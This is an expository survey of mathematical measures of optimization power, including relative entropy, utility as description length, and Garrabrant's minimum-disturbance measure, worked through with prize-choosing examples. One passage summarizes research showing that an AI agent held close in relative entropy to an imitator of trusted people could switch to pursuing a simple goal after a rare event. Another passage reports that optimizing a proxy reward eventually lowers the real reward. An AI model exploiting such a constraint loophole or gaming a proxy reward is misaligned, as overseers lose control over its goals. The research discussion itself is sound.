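The theorem holds only if the layers are in causal order. The reader who mentioned the second law noticed that some arrows in Wentworth's diagram pointed from later layers back to earlier ones. Wentworth replied that this should not matter, since reversing all the arrows in a chain still describes the same probabilities. That is true for a single distribution, but the theorem compares two. Suppose a label shows only whether a prize is among the best four. With the better-of-two chooser, the relative entropy is 0.19 bits for the label and 0.27 for the prize, so it would rise if the label were the first layer and the prize the second. This reversed order breaks the theorem's assumption because the probability of each prize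 given the label depends on who chose the prize.

The first layer must also include whatever the optimizer responds to. The better-of-two chooser keeps each draw half the time, as a coin toss would, so the choice alone has 0 bits, yet the resulting prize has 0.27. The chooser has seen the draws, so "keep the first" leads to better prizes than it would after a coin toss. If the first layer contains the draws as well as the choice, it has 0.875 bits, because the two draws differ in 56 of 64 cases, and in those the chooser always keeps the better one, while a coin toss would keep it half the time. The bits now fall from 0.875 in the first layer to 0.27 in the prize, as the theorem requires. Mutual information describes what such observations contribute.

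Another reader, ACrackedPot, suggested that one step could make a later step more effective, so that optimization would grow with distance. For example, suppose there are 128 equally likely states, and a later step merges the first 64 in groups of four and the rest in pairs. Without an earlier step, 48 states remain. If an earlier step first moves everything into the first 64 states, only 16 remain. Measured by the number of states, the earlier step's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 3. But this overstates the change because it leaves out the states' probabilities. Without the earlier step, the 16 final states had a total probability of one half, so the relative entropy is still 1 bit.

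### The game player

A reader checked the theorem against an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second, or 36 million an hour. If the reference player presses keys at random, any particular hour-long sequence has a probability of 2 to the power −36,000,000. If the right sequence would make an event certain, such as every character in the game falling over dead at the same moment, that event must be at least that likely with random keys. Wentworth confirmed this interpretation. The bound holds even if the player watches the screen and reacts, because random keys have the same chance of matching each reaction.

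tgbrooks, in *All of tgbrooks's Comments + Replies*, objected that nobody's game starts pressing random keys when they walk away from it. An idle player enters only zeros. With that reference, any other sequence has infinite relative entropy, and the theorem sets no limit on what the player can do. With random keys there is a limit, but tgbrooks found it trivial: if an action had a certain chance of happening anyway, so did its consequences.

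The criticism is fair for an event that a player makes certain. The theorem is more informative when influence is partial, as with the courier, because it also limits how far a player can shift the odds. But the limit depends heavily on the reference. A commenter, kave, proposed using a player who acts on instinct as the reference, perhaps simulated by a model that predicts each input from the previous few. If such a player had a 1% chance of making the less usual input each time, a sequence of only unusual inputs would have about 239 million bits. No reference can bring the maximum below 36 million, because the probabilities of all the sequences must add up to 1. Random keys therefore give the tightest possible limit, although they are a poor model of an absent player.

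kave also considered the origin of the reference distribution to be outside the scope of Wentworth's work, much like the origin of the probabilities in statistical mechanics. That leaves the theorem intact, but a number of bits means little until someone has settled the question.

### A few lines of code

Another reader imagined sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then optimizes every aspect of the world. If the program is 1,000 characters long, at 8 bits each, random typing would produce it with probability 2 to the power −8,000. The sender has therefore applied at most 8,000 bits, however much the world changes. The superintelligence's own efforts don't add to this total, because the theorem assumes that the server would run the same code in the same way whoever sent it.

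Wentworth accepted the example but replied that these lines don't let the sender choose what the superintelligence will aim for. Specifying a target takes more bits. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the sender wants to be able to make any one of 1,024 mutually exclusive futures certain. The futures' reference probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one future has a probability of 1/1,024 or less, and making it certain takes at least 10 bits. A sender who doesn't care which future occurs may need fewer.

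In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove an upper bound on the relative entropy. They consider an AI agent that earns rewards but must stay close, in relative entropy, to a model that imitates trusted people. The imitator is an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and gives less weight to those with longer programs. One hypothesis is that the people will behave as usual until some unprecedented event, then pursue a particular utility function almost perfectly. Nothing observed before the event is evidence against this hypothesis. Its program need only be longer than the ordinary hypothesis's program by the length required to describe the utility function, the event and a target level of success, plus a constant.

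The agent can therefore switch to pursuing that utility function after the event, and this adds at most the extra length, in bits, to the relative entropy, however long the pursuit continues. For a simple goal, such as maximizing total reward, that may be very few bits. The increase is small because the imitator's uncertainty leaves some probability on the switch, even though the people it imitates might never have behaved that way. A small relative entropy from the imitator therefore does not imply a small one from the people.

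### Better and worse score alike

Wentworth's measure shows how strongly a system steers toward some outcomes, regardless of whether anyone would want them. A person who keeps the worse of two draws gets the same probabilities as the better-of-two chooser, in reverse order, and scores the same 0.27 bits. Someone who always takes the worst prize scores 3 bits, as does someone who always takes the prize worth 3.

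Relative entropy can also be large when nothing gets better or worse. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which studies changes to the software that lets language models act as agents, compares an agent with a possible replacement on two tasks. Both agents earn the same expected reward on each task, but on one task the replacement always produces an output that the current agent never would, so the relative entropy is infinite.

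A small relative entropy is more informative, because it limits how much the expected reward can change. The same work uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1 can change by at most the square root of half the relative entropy in nats. With a relative entropy of 0.27 bits and prizes worth 0 to 7, the average prize can move by at most about 2.14 from its default of 3.5. The better-of-two chooser raises it by 1.31, and the keep-the-worse chooser lowers it by the same amount.

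Cohen and colleagues describe experiments in which Leo Gao's group trained systems to maximize a simplified reward while tracking a "real" one. The group measured the amount of optimization as relative entropy from the starting policy. As optimization increased, the real reward rose and then fell, roughly following a parabola.

A participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* sketched a way to restore preferences to relative entropy by replacing the probability of each outcome inside the logarithm with the probability of doing at least that well. The better-of-two chooser then scores about 0.66 bits and the keep-the-worse chooser about −0.57, so the sign separates improvement from harm. But always taking the worst prize scores 0, the same as drawing at random, because everyone is certain to do at least as well as the worst prize. A chooser who switched from keeping the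 worse of two draws to always taking the worst prize would therefore raise their score.

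## Treating utility as log-probability

Relative entropy from a default does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. One way to account for preferences is to choose a reference distribution that gives better outcomes higher probabilities, then measure how well a system's outcomes fit it. This requires a rule for converting utilities into probabilities, and under certain conditions only one kind of rule is possible.

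### Why additivity leads to the logarithm

Suppose every event has a reward that may depend on what has already happened. In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun (2009) set three requirements for these rewards.

1. Every reward is a real number.
2. Rewards add up over joint events. The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant for someone who already has the coffee.
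3. Rewards rank events as their probabilities do, so one event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

The second requirement doesn't make two coffees worth twice as much as one, because the second coffee's reward takes the first into account. Ortega and Braun proved that only one kind of function meets all three requirements:

r(x) = k log P(x),

where k is any positive constant. The reward of an event is therefore minus its surprisal, in some unit.

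The proof begins with the third requirement, which implies that equally probable events have equal rewards. The reward is then a function of probability alone, g(p). Now take n events in a row, each with probability p given the ones before it. Their joint probability is pⁿ and their joint reward is n times g(p), so

g(pⁿ) = n g(p).

The logarithm has this property, and the ranking requirement rules out every other function. For example, three events in a row, each with probability 1/10, have a joint probability of 1/1,000, which lies between the probabilities of nine coin flips all landing heads (1/512) and ten (1/1,024). Their joint reward must therefore be between 9 and 10 times the reward of one head, so each event has between 3 and 3.33 times that reward. Thirty in a row narrow the range to between 3.3 and 3.33, and longer runs converge on log₂ 10, about 3.32. Shannon's uniqueness proof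 for entropy uses the same bounding argument. The argument requires a wide range of events, and the eight prizes alone would not determine the conversion exactly.

### Does more desirable mean more probable?

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, define the utility gained from A, given B, as the utility of A and B together minus the utility of B alone. Gains defined this way add up automatically, whatever the utilities are. The third requirement, that a gain depends only on an event's probability and rises with it, forces the logarithm.

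They justify this assumption by arguing that behaviour reveals preferences. If a system produces some histories more often than others, an observer can describe it as preferring them, even if it has no explicit reward signal. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) calls this interpretation "teleological", meaning that A is more probable than B because A is more desirable. The 2011 version assumes that the decision-maker can freely choose any probability distribution, and it reverses the ranking for an adversary, who makes desirable events less probable.

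The better-of-two chooser doesn't have that freedom. Prize x has probability (2x + 1)/64, so the inferred reward rises by log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, between the prizes worth 0 and 1, but by only 0.21 bits between those worth 6 and 7. The prizes are evenly spaced in actual worth, and the uneven gaps in inferred reward come from drawing twice. Someone with a single draw would appear to value all eight prizes equally, however much they wanted the best one.

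The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues also identify utility with log-probability in active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the observations they expect. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, objects that people born into poverty may be very likely to lack basic goods, but that doesn't make the lack desirable. The usual defence is that ancestors who spent much of their time in bad states were less likely to reproduce, so their descendants evolved to believe that bad states are improbable. At best this explains a rough correlation, but the theorem needs an exact ranking. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* objects to equating the two at all, because beliefs should change to fit the world, whereas desires are satisfied when the world changes to fit them. A person who finds an empty pocket should stop believing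 that the keys are in it, but can still want them to be there.

Treating utility as log-probability also has an odd consequence for uncertain events. An event that is certain has the highest possible reward, zero, and adding possibilities to an event never lowers its reward. "The best prize or the worst" therefore has at least as high a reward as "the best prize", whereas expected utility theory would put the value of the first between the values of the two prizes.

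*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) avoids most of these problems by applying the axioms to costs instead of rewards. The surprisal of an event measures the cost of bringing it about, and utility is a separate quantity that shifts an initial distribution p₀ to a new one, p, proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)). It is much easier to believe that improbable events are costly than that they are undesirable. An outcome can also be common by default, without anyone wanting it. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) points out that active inference loses this distinction because it combines the utilities and the initial distribution into a single fixed distribution.

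### From a utility function to a code

The conversion also works in the other direction, from utilities to probabilities, and then it no longer needs the claim that desirable things are likely. Ortega and Braun included such a construction in 2009. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, made it the basis of an account of optimization. Take any utility function u on finitely many outcomes, exponentiate it, and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

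Q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^(αu(x)).

Here α is any positive number. Q describes what the optimizer is aiming for and need not be anyone's forecast. An ideal code for Q gives outcome x a length of

−log₂ Q(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x).

If the outcomes really follow a distribution P, the average length is log₂ Z − αE[u], where E[u] is the expected utility under P. The system's behaviour affects only E[u], so whatever raises expected utility shortens the average description. In Wentworth's example, the code has short descriptions for worlds that contain a house and long ones for worlds that contain piles of lumber, so a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the world's description.

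For the eight prizes with α = 1, Z is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 255. The prize worth 0 has a code length of 7.99 bits, and every extra unit of worth saves exactly one bit, down to 0.99 bits for the best prize. (Real codewords have whole numbers of digits, but coding many outcomes together makes the rounding negligible.)

The average code length is the cross-entropy of P and Q, which exceeds the entropy of P by the relative entropy:

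−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

An optimizer can thus shorten descriptions by making outcomes more predictable, making their distribution more like Q, or both. Wentworth's post reverses the arguments of the relative entropy, a slip that a reviewer, Leon Lang, noticed.

| Chooser | Average worth | Average code length | Entropy | Relative entropy from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single random draw | 3.5 | 4.49 | 3 | 1.49 |
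| Better of two draws | 4.81 | 3.18 | 2.73 | 0.45 |
| Always the best | 7 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Prizes distributed as Q | 6.03 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0 |

Wentworth's later measure uses relative entropy as the distance from a default distribution, with a larger distance meaning stronger optimization. When utility is treated as log-probability, there is no default distribution, and relative entropy is instead the distance from the target distribution, so a smaller distance is better.

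Relative entropy alone also ranks the choosers wrongly. Always taking the best prize is farther from Q than keeping the better of two draws, and the chooser closest to Q gets almost a full unit less average worth than one that always takes the best prize. "Make the world look like Q" is therefore equivalent to maximizing utility only if entropy is fixed. Wentworth suggests that thermodynamics may prevent an agent from reducing the entropy, or that an analyst can fix it by adding variables nobody cares about to the description of the world. For example, if an agent decides whether a coin toss or a die roll will determine a result, the choice affects the result's entropy. But if both happen anyway and the description includes both, the total entropy is the same whichever the agent chooses.

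The same method works for the prizes if each chooser is given enough random digits to bring its total entropy to 3 bits, and the code uses 3 bits for the digits whatever they are. The relative entropies then become 4.49, 3.18, 0.99 and 1.96 bits, which are the original code lengths, so they rank the choosers correctly. The digits' only purpose is to make this equivalence exact.

### What Wentworth hoped to gain

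An ordinary utility function is a list of numbers that predicts choices. Wentworth wanted to give it more meaning by interpreting it as a model that the agent tries to make the world resemble. He also considered the information-theoretic foundations of probability more solid than those based on coherence theorems. These theorems show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will waste some resource, typically money. Wentworth imagined replacing money with negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, and proving coherence theorems in purely information-theoretic terms. He expected such foundations to suit agents that are part of the world they act on.

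A reader, localdeity, tested the link to resources with an example of ten heavy rocks and a wall of 100 cubbyholes. Filling the top row narrows the possibilities exactly as much as filling the bottom row, but it takes more work. Wentworth replied that the agent could have used the extra energy for something else, so the energy use would appear in a description of the wider world. This reply is reasonable, but it requires a code for the wider world, and a description of the rocks alone doesn't include the difference in work.

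Wentworth guessed that Friston had the same idea first. In the comments, MacDermott confirmed that one of the two terms in Friston's formula for choosing policies is exactly this cross-entropy. The other term rewards an agent for gaining information. *Active inference* (2019) uses the same exponentiate-and-normalize step to turn utilities into "prior preferences". *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) derives an agent from expected utility and an information constraint. It finds that this agent has the same objective as an active inference agent if both can observe the full state of the world, but a different one if they can't.

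### Utilities without an upper limit

Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the equivalence could apply to an agent that always wants more paperclips. Its utility has no upper limit, but a description can't be shorter than zero bits, so any code has a shortest description and therefore a best outcome. Rohin Shah's intuitive answer was that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone optimizes it, which leaves more bits to save.

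Wentworth's answer was more technical. Very negative utilities cause no trouble, because exponentiating them gives probabilities close to zero. The trouble comes when the exponentials have an infinite sum, which can happen even if utility is bounded: if every number of paperclips has a utility of 1, the sum over infinitely many numbers is still infinite. Wentworth therefore starts with a finite model that allows fewer than n paperclips and lets n grow. With one unit of utility per paperclip and α = 1, x paperclips have a code length of

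log₂(2ⁿ − 1) − x,

or very nearly n − x bits. If n is 1,000, ten paperclips take about 990 bits and eleven take about 989. If n is a million, they take about 999,990 and 999,989. The lengths go to infinity, but the difference stays at one bit, so an analyst can drop the part that grows and keep the comparison. Information theorists treat continuous variables in a similar way, since specifying a real number exactly would also take infinitely many bits.

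This preserves the ranking of policies wherever their expected utilities are finite, but loses much of the interpretation. In each finite model, the largest allowed number of paperclips has a probability of about one half. As n grows, the probability of every particular number goes to zero, so there is no limiting distribution for the world to resemble. Only differences in code length remain, and these are differences in utility multiplied by α.

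### Doubling the utility doubles the bits

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's objection in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also applies to finite cases. When α is 1, the number of bits one action saves over another equals the extra expected utility it brings. Compared with a single random draw, the better-of-two chooser raises the average value from 3.5 to 4.81, a gain of 1.31 bits. Doubling every prize's value raises the gain to 2.63 bits, although the chooser makes the same choices. Multiplying the original values by ten and adding a hundred gives 13.1 bits, even though describing a prize drawn at random takes only 3 bits. The normalization removes the added hundred but not the factor of ten.

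Ortega and Braun could treat their constant k as a choice of unit because they started from a given probability distribution, so changing k changes the rewards but not the distribution. If we start from utilities instead, rescaling them changes Q itself. Doubling the utilities, for example, raises the probability Q gives the best prize from about one half to about three quarters. Wentworth noted in his post that every positive α leads to the same choices. This means that the choices can't determine how many bits the agent has gained. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later made invariance under such rescaling a formal requirement for a measure of optimization.

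In the comments, Wentworth argued that compression gives changes a meaningful size, which utility alone doesn't. He was answering another of localdeity's examples, in which the world has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely states and someone dislikes a quarter of them. Restricting the world to the other three quarters lowers the number of bits needed to specify the state from 100 to 99.58. Wentworth considered this small saving appropriate, since such preferences are easy to satisfy. But the 0.42 bits saved are the relative entropy from the default, which has a definite size but doesn't measure utility. If disliked states have utility 0 and the others 1, the average code length under Q falls by α/4 bits, and α can be any positive number.

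### A price for bits

The conversion is more useful when utility and information are both at stake and there is a price at which to trade them. Ortega and Braun's 2012 decision-maker maximizes

E[U] − (1/β) D(p‖p₀),

the expected utility minus a charge for moving away from the initial distribution p₀. Suppose each bit of relative entropy from the default costs one unit of worth. Always taking the best prize then yields 7 − 3 = 4, and keeping the better of two draws yields 4.81 − 0.27 = 4.54. The best possible distribution is Q, which yields 6.03 − 1.04 = 4.99. Policies that favour actions exponentially in this way are soft-optimal, and maximum entropy goal-directedness relies on them.

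If each bit uses up a fixed amount of utility, doubling the prizes' values makes extra bits more worthwhile, and the decision-maker should take the best prize three quarters of the time instead of half. The scale of the utility function therefore affects behaviour. Similarly, in active inference, doubling the utilities makes an agent care less about gaining information relative to obtaining what it prefers.

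Ortega and Braun use physics to work out how much energy it takes to fix one bit. Halving the space available to a gas molecule in a box at temperature T fixes one bit and takes kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions also fixes one bit, but takes more energy. Even when the energy is known exactly, someone still has to decide how much utility a joule is worth.

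Treating utility as log-probability also expresses the penalty for false beliefs in the same unit as reward. When an agent interacts with its surroundings, Ortega and Braun's version of its expected reward includes a penalty equal to the relative entropy between the true distribution of its observations and the one it predicts. In one of their examples, an agent watches a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. At first it treats heads and tails as equally likely, so the penalty is 0.53 bits per toss. The penalty falls toward zero as the agent learns the bias.

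The equivalence also lets programmers use statistical inference to plan. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes a technique that adds a yes-or-no variable for "success", which is more probable for better outcomes, and then infers the outcome given success. For the prizes, one could draw at random, always accept the best prize, accept the second best half the time, the third best a quarter of the time and so on, and draw again after each rejection. The accepted prizes follow Q exactly, and getting one takes about four draws on average. Gershman calls this kind of planning a "notational variant" of ordinary decision theory as long as utilities and log-probabilities coincide, but adds that the change of notation can lead to different approximations, and so to different predictions about how a brain behaves.

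## Garrabrant's minimum disturbance and the limits on a utility-based measure

Doubling the utilities doubles the bits in Wentworth's conversion, and adding an impossible outcome changes the utility-weighted version of Yudkowsky's measure. After running into both problems, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel turned to Shannon's method. In *Optimisation Measures*, they list the properties a utility-based measure should have, then look for formulas that have them all.

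### Six requirements and a seventh

Let p be the default distribution, q and r the outcome distributions that two actions produce, and u a utility function on finitely many outcomes. E_q[u] is the expected utility under q. A measure OP(p, q, u) gives a number, which may be negative or infinite. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel started with six formal requirements.

1. Continuity: small changes in p, q or u make only small changes in the score.
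2. Invariance to scaling: OP(p, q, αu) = OP(p, q, u) for every α > 0.
3. Invariance to translation: OP(p, q, u + β) = OP(p, q, u) for every constant β.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(p, q, u) = 0 whenever E_q[u] = E_p[u].
5. Strict monotonicity: OP(p, q, u) > OP(p, r, u) whenever E_q[u] > E_r[u].
6. Convex-linearity: OP(p, λq + (1 − λ)r, u) = λOP(p, q, u) + (1 − λ)OP(p, r, u) for every λ from 0 to 1.

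The score must satisfy the two invariance requirements because a utility scale has no natural zero or unit. The fourth and fifth requirements together give the score the same sign as the change in expected utility, so harm counts as negative optimization.

Convex-linearity requires that if someone tosses a coin to choose between two policies, the resulting score is the average of the two policies' scores. This holds exactly when every outcome has its own score and a policy's score is the average over the outcomes it produces. Entropy has this structure because it averages the surprisals of single outcomes, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted optimization to have it too.

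Their seventh, informal requirement is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". A measure is weird if an outcome with no chance of happening can change it drastically. It is interesting if it might lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utilities directly, so a measure that merely repeats expected utility is not interesting.

### Back to expected utility

Proposition 1 of *Optimisation Measures* states that the six formal requirements hold exactly when

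OP(p, q, u) = E_q[v],

where v is a version of u, rescaled and shifted so that E_p[v] = 0, that depends continuously on p and u. This is the same as

OP(p, q, u) = c × (E_q[u] − E_p[u]),

where c is a positive number that may depend on the default and the utility function but not on what the system does.

The eight prizes show how the proof works. Convex-linearity gives each prize its own score. Now compare getting the prize worth 5 for certain with a gamble that gives the best prize with probability 5/7 and the worst prize otherwise. Both have an average worth of 5. If the gamble's odds improve slightly, strict monotonicity places it above the certain prize, and if they worsen slightly, below. The score of the prize worth 5 must therefore lie exactly 5/7 of the way from the worst prize's score to the best prize's. The same argument applies to the other prizes, so the scores are as evenly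 spaced as the worths. (For the general case, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem: two utility functions that rank all gambles alike differ only in zero and unit.)

The fourth requirement is that the default scores 0. Its average worth is 3.5, so the prize worth x scores c(x − 3.5). Invariance to scaling means that c must halve when the worths double, and continuity means that c must vary continuously. Conversely, any formula of this form meets all six requirements.

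Within a single problem, every measure that meets the six requirements gives the better-of-two chooser 1.31c and the always-the-best chooser 3.5c, so the first score is exactly three eighths (37.5%) of the second. No such measure can reproduce the 54% given by Yudkowsky's measure or the 9% given by Wentworth's relative entropy.

The proposition needs to exclude utility functions that value every outcome equally, because the six requirements are inconsistent otherwise. If someone keeps halving all the utilities, invariance to scaling keeps the score fixed, and continuity extends that score to the limit, where all outcomes are worth the same. The fourth requirement makes the score there 0, so it must have been 0 all along, which contradicts strict monotonicity. The example formula in *Optimisation Measures* divides the gain in expected utility by the utility difference between two fixed outcomes,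 which gives the wrong sign for anyone who prefers the second outcome to the first. Dividing by the utility difference between the best and worst outcomes avoids this.

### The factor that remains free

The proposition leaves c almost unspecified, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel acknowledge that a subtler choice of c might still produce something interesting. Readers have suggested several. AlexMennen had already proposed dividing by a standard deviation in a comment on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* later suggested measuring the gain in standard deviations of utility under the default. On that measure, the better-of-two chooser scores 0.57 and the always-the-best chooser scores 1.53. The same commenter suggested dividing by the largest possible gain, which makes the scores 0.375 and 1, and recommended not using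 bits at all for any measure that uses utilities.

Multiplying the last pair of scores by the entropy of the default, which is 3 bits, converts them back to bits, giving 1.125 and 3. This formula meets all six requirements if every outcome has nonzero probability under the default. But the entropy only supplies a unit, and the formula gives no more information about the choosers than their average prizes do.

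Shannon's requirements leave only the unit open. Here c can be different for every default and every utility function. The reason is that Shannon's grouping rule connects the entropies of different distributions, whereas nothing in the six requirements connects the scores of different problems. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered this the most promising gap to fill. One of their suggestions is that optimization should add up over successive steps:

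OP(p₁, p₃, u) = OP(p₁, p₂, u) + OP(p₂, p₃, u).

They didn't work out the consequences, which follow quickly for measures of the form above. The total gain in expected utility is the sum of the two steps' gains, so the equation can hold for every choice of steps only if c is the same whether the starting point is p₁ or p₂. This means c can't depend on the default, which excludes the standard deviation, the largest possible gain and the entropy, and leaves little more than a utility function with a standard unit.

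The value of c matters only when comparing systems with different defaults or goals, because otherwise it cancels out. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* doubted that such comparisons make sense. Suppose two identical agents have different goals, one easy and the other impossible. They could be considered equally good optimizers, because only their goals differ, or the first could be considered better, because it succeeds. MacDermott leaned toward considering the first better but agreed that the comparison can be unfair. The six requirements don't settle the question, because any answer amounts to a choice of c.

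### Two older proposals

Yudkowsky's measure can't meet the fifth requirement. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another produces the worst or the best with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, the middle scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58, and the best scores log₂ 3, or 1.58. The first action therefore gets 0.58 bits and the second averages 0.79, although the first has the higher expected utility.

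The problem affects every measure that uses only a preference ordering. If the middle outcome has a utility of 1 instead of 3, the ordering is unchanged but the second action is now better. Such a measure must give the same pair of scores in both cases, so it ranks the actions wrongly in at least one of them. Yudkowsky's measure is also discontinuous. If the prize worth 6 gradually becomes more valuable, the best prize scores 3 bits until the two are tied, when its score drops to 2.

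Altair's 2012 proposal has the opposite profile. Altair imagined a distribution that changes over time and wanted a measure of optimization at each moment. Its sign should be the sign of the rate of change of expected utility. Constant positive optimization should also make expected utility grow exponentially, because a process that improves itself gets increasing returns. These two criteria led Altair to

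OP = (dE[u]/dt) / |E[u]|.

If this equals a constant k and expected utility is positive, expected utility grows in proportion to e^(kt). MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's version for two distributions is (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|. It gives 0.375 for the chooser that takes the better of two prizes and 1 for the chooser that always takes the best. Adding 100 to the value of every prize reduces the first score to about 0.013, so the formula isn't invariant to translation. It is also undefined when the default's expected utility is zero.

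Altair was uneasy about the absolute value and the singularity, but tried to interpret them. Every optimizer needs resources, and one with none can do nothing, so having no resources might be a natural zero for utility. Getting close to zero would then mean losing the last chance to optimize. One reader replied that Altair was confusing the utility of the present state of the world with the resources for improving later states. The same reader rejected exponential growth as a criterion, arguing that expected utility should grow exponentially only if optimization power does. Both objections seem right. Someone can have plenty of resources in a world they find terrible, and expected utility theory doesn't require their utility to be zero when they have no resources.

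### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested giving up convex-linearity. The idea starts with a measure of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of whether the change is good. Armstrong had already mused in *How to measure optimisation power* about using measures of low impact in reverse, to detect large departures from the status quo. Garrabrant's refinement is to credit an action only with the least disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility. Any further disturbance is wasted motion. With relative entropy as the disturbance, the score for a gain is

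OP⁺ = min D(p‖p′), over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_q[u].

For the better-of-two chooser, p′ ranges over all distributions of the eight prizes with an average worth of at least 4.81. Finding the best of them looks like a problem with eight unknowns, but *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) gives a formula, due to Honda and Takemura, that has only one. In the present notation, with m for the average to be reached, the minimum equals the largest value of

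Σ p(x) log(1 + λ(m − u(x)))

over the numbers λ from 0 to 1/(7 − m), where 7 is the highest worth. For m = 4.81, the best λ is about 0.274, and the score is 0.171 nats, or 0.247 bits. The corresponding distribution divides each default probability by 1 + λ(m − u(x)). It gives the best prize a probability of 31%, against 23% for the actual chooser, and the worst prize 5%, against 2%. The full relative entropy from the default to the chooser's distribution is 0.381 bits, so about a third of the disturbance was wasted.

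The chooser who always takes the best prize has an infinite score, because only that chooser's own distribution has an average worth of 7, and its relative entropy is infinite when the default is the first argument. A chooser who takes the best prize 99% of the time and otherwise draws at random scores only 5.2 bits, and raising the 99% to 99.9% brings the score to 8.1 bits.

For losses, the formula in *Optimisation Measures* asks how much disturbance it would take to get from the result back to something as good as the default:

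OP⁻ = min D(q‖p′), over all p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_p[u].

The overall score is OP⁺ − OP⁻, and at least one of the two terms is always zero. Harm therefore lowers a system's score, whereas the maximum entropy goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) is unsigned.

| Measure | Always the worst | Worse of two | Single random draw | Better of two | Always the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
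| Yudkowsky, averaged (bits) | 0 | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.61 | 3 |
| Utility-weighted version (bits) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 2 |
| Altair's formula | −1 | −0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Garrabrant (bits) | −1 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.25 | ∞ |

The last row shows that convex-linearity fails. Someone who tosses a coin to decide between drawing at random and taking the best prize scores 0.46 bits, whereas the average of the scores for those two options, zero and infinity, is infinite. Single prizes therefore can't be given scores that average to a chooser's score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without the information content of single outcomes, and consider it acceptable for anyone who doesn't care about that analogy.

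### The same quantity in bandit theory

Statisticians already knew Garrabrant's gain term from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts and tries to lose as little as possible while finding out which is best. The term is the smallest relative entropy from one machine's payouts to any distribution with a higher average than a given target, which Garivier, Hadiji and colleagues (2018) call the key quantity of the subject in *KL-UCB-switch*. Any strategy that does reasonably well on every such problem must, in the long run, try an inferior machine at least ln T / K times in T plays, where K is this quantity in nats, with the best machine's average as the target.

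Suppose one machine gives a random prize and another gives prizes with an average worth of 4.81. Then K is 0.171, and by the formula the gambler must try the worse machine about 81 times in a million plays to be confident enough that it isn't the better one. If the other machine always gave the best prize, K would be infinite, because a single lesser prize from the first machine would prove that it wasn't as good. Ng (2026), in *The Single-Copy Quantum Bandit Is Classical*, found that the same quantity sets the limit when the machines supply unknown quantum states that the learner measures one at a time.

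Garrabrant's gain term thus has a practical meaning, as entropy does through Shannon's coding theorems. It measures how quickly a person watching the default could rule out that it was as good as the optimized result, which needn't match how hard the result was to produce. A robot that always tidies a room has an infinite score even if the room would have been tidy anyway with a probability of 99.99%, since one untidy day would distinguish the two cases.

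Bandit theory also gives a quantitative version of strict monotonicity for gains. Garivier and colleagues show that, for utilities between 0 and 1, raising the target by ε to a new level μ increases the quantity by at least 2ε² nats and at most ε/(1 − μ) nats. The upper limit grows without bound as μ approaches 1.

### Losses, jackpots and many boxes

*Optimisation Measures* proves that Garrabrant's measure meets every requirement except convex-linearity. The argument for monotonicity works for gains. If one result is better than another, one can take the distribution closest to the default that matches the better result and mix in a little of the default. The mixture is even closer to the default and, if the amount mixed in is small enough, still better than the worse result, so the worse result must have a lower score.

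The proof describes the case of losses as similar, but the claim is false for losses. Someone who always takes the prize worth 3 has a loss of log₂(8/7), or 0.19 bits, because the nearest distribution with an average of 3.5 keeps that prize with probability 7/8 and otherwise gives the best. Someone who takes the worst prize 60% of the time and the best 40% of the time has a lower average, 2.8, but loses only 0.03 bits, because making the odds even is enough to reach 3.5. For gains, the first argument of the relative entropy is always the default, so the measure depends on the result only through its expected utility. The first argument for losses is the result itself, so its whole distribution matters.

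A footnote suggests another formula for losses that are deliberate instead of accidental, which measures the least disturbance needed to do even worse. As printed, the formula only requires a result no better than the default. The default meets that condition, so the formula always gives zero. If it required a result no better than the actual one, it would mirror the formula for gains and restore monotonicity. The worse-of-two chooser would then score −0.25 bits, and the always-the-worst chooser would score minus infinity.

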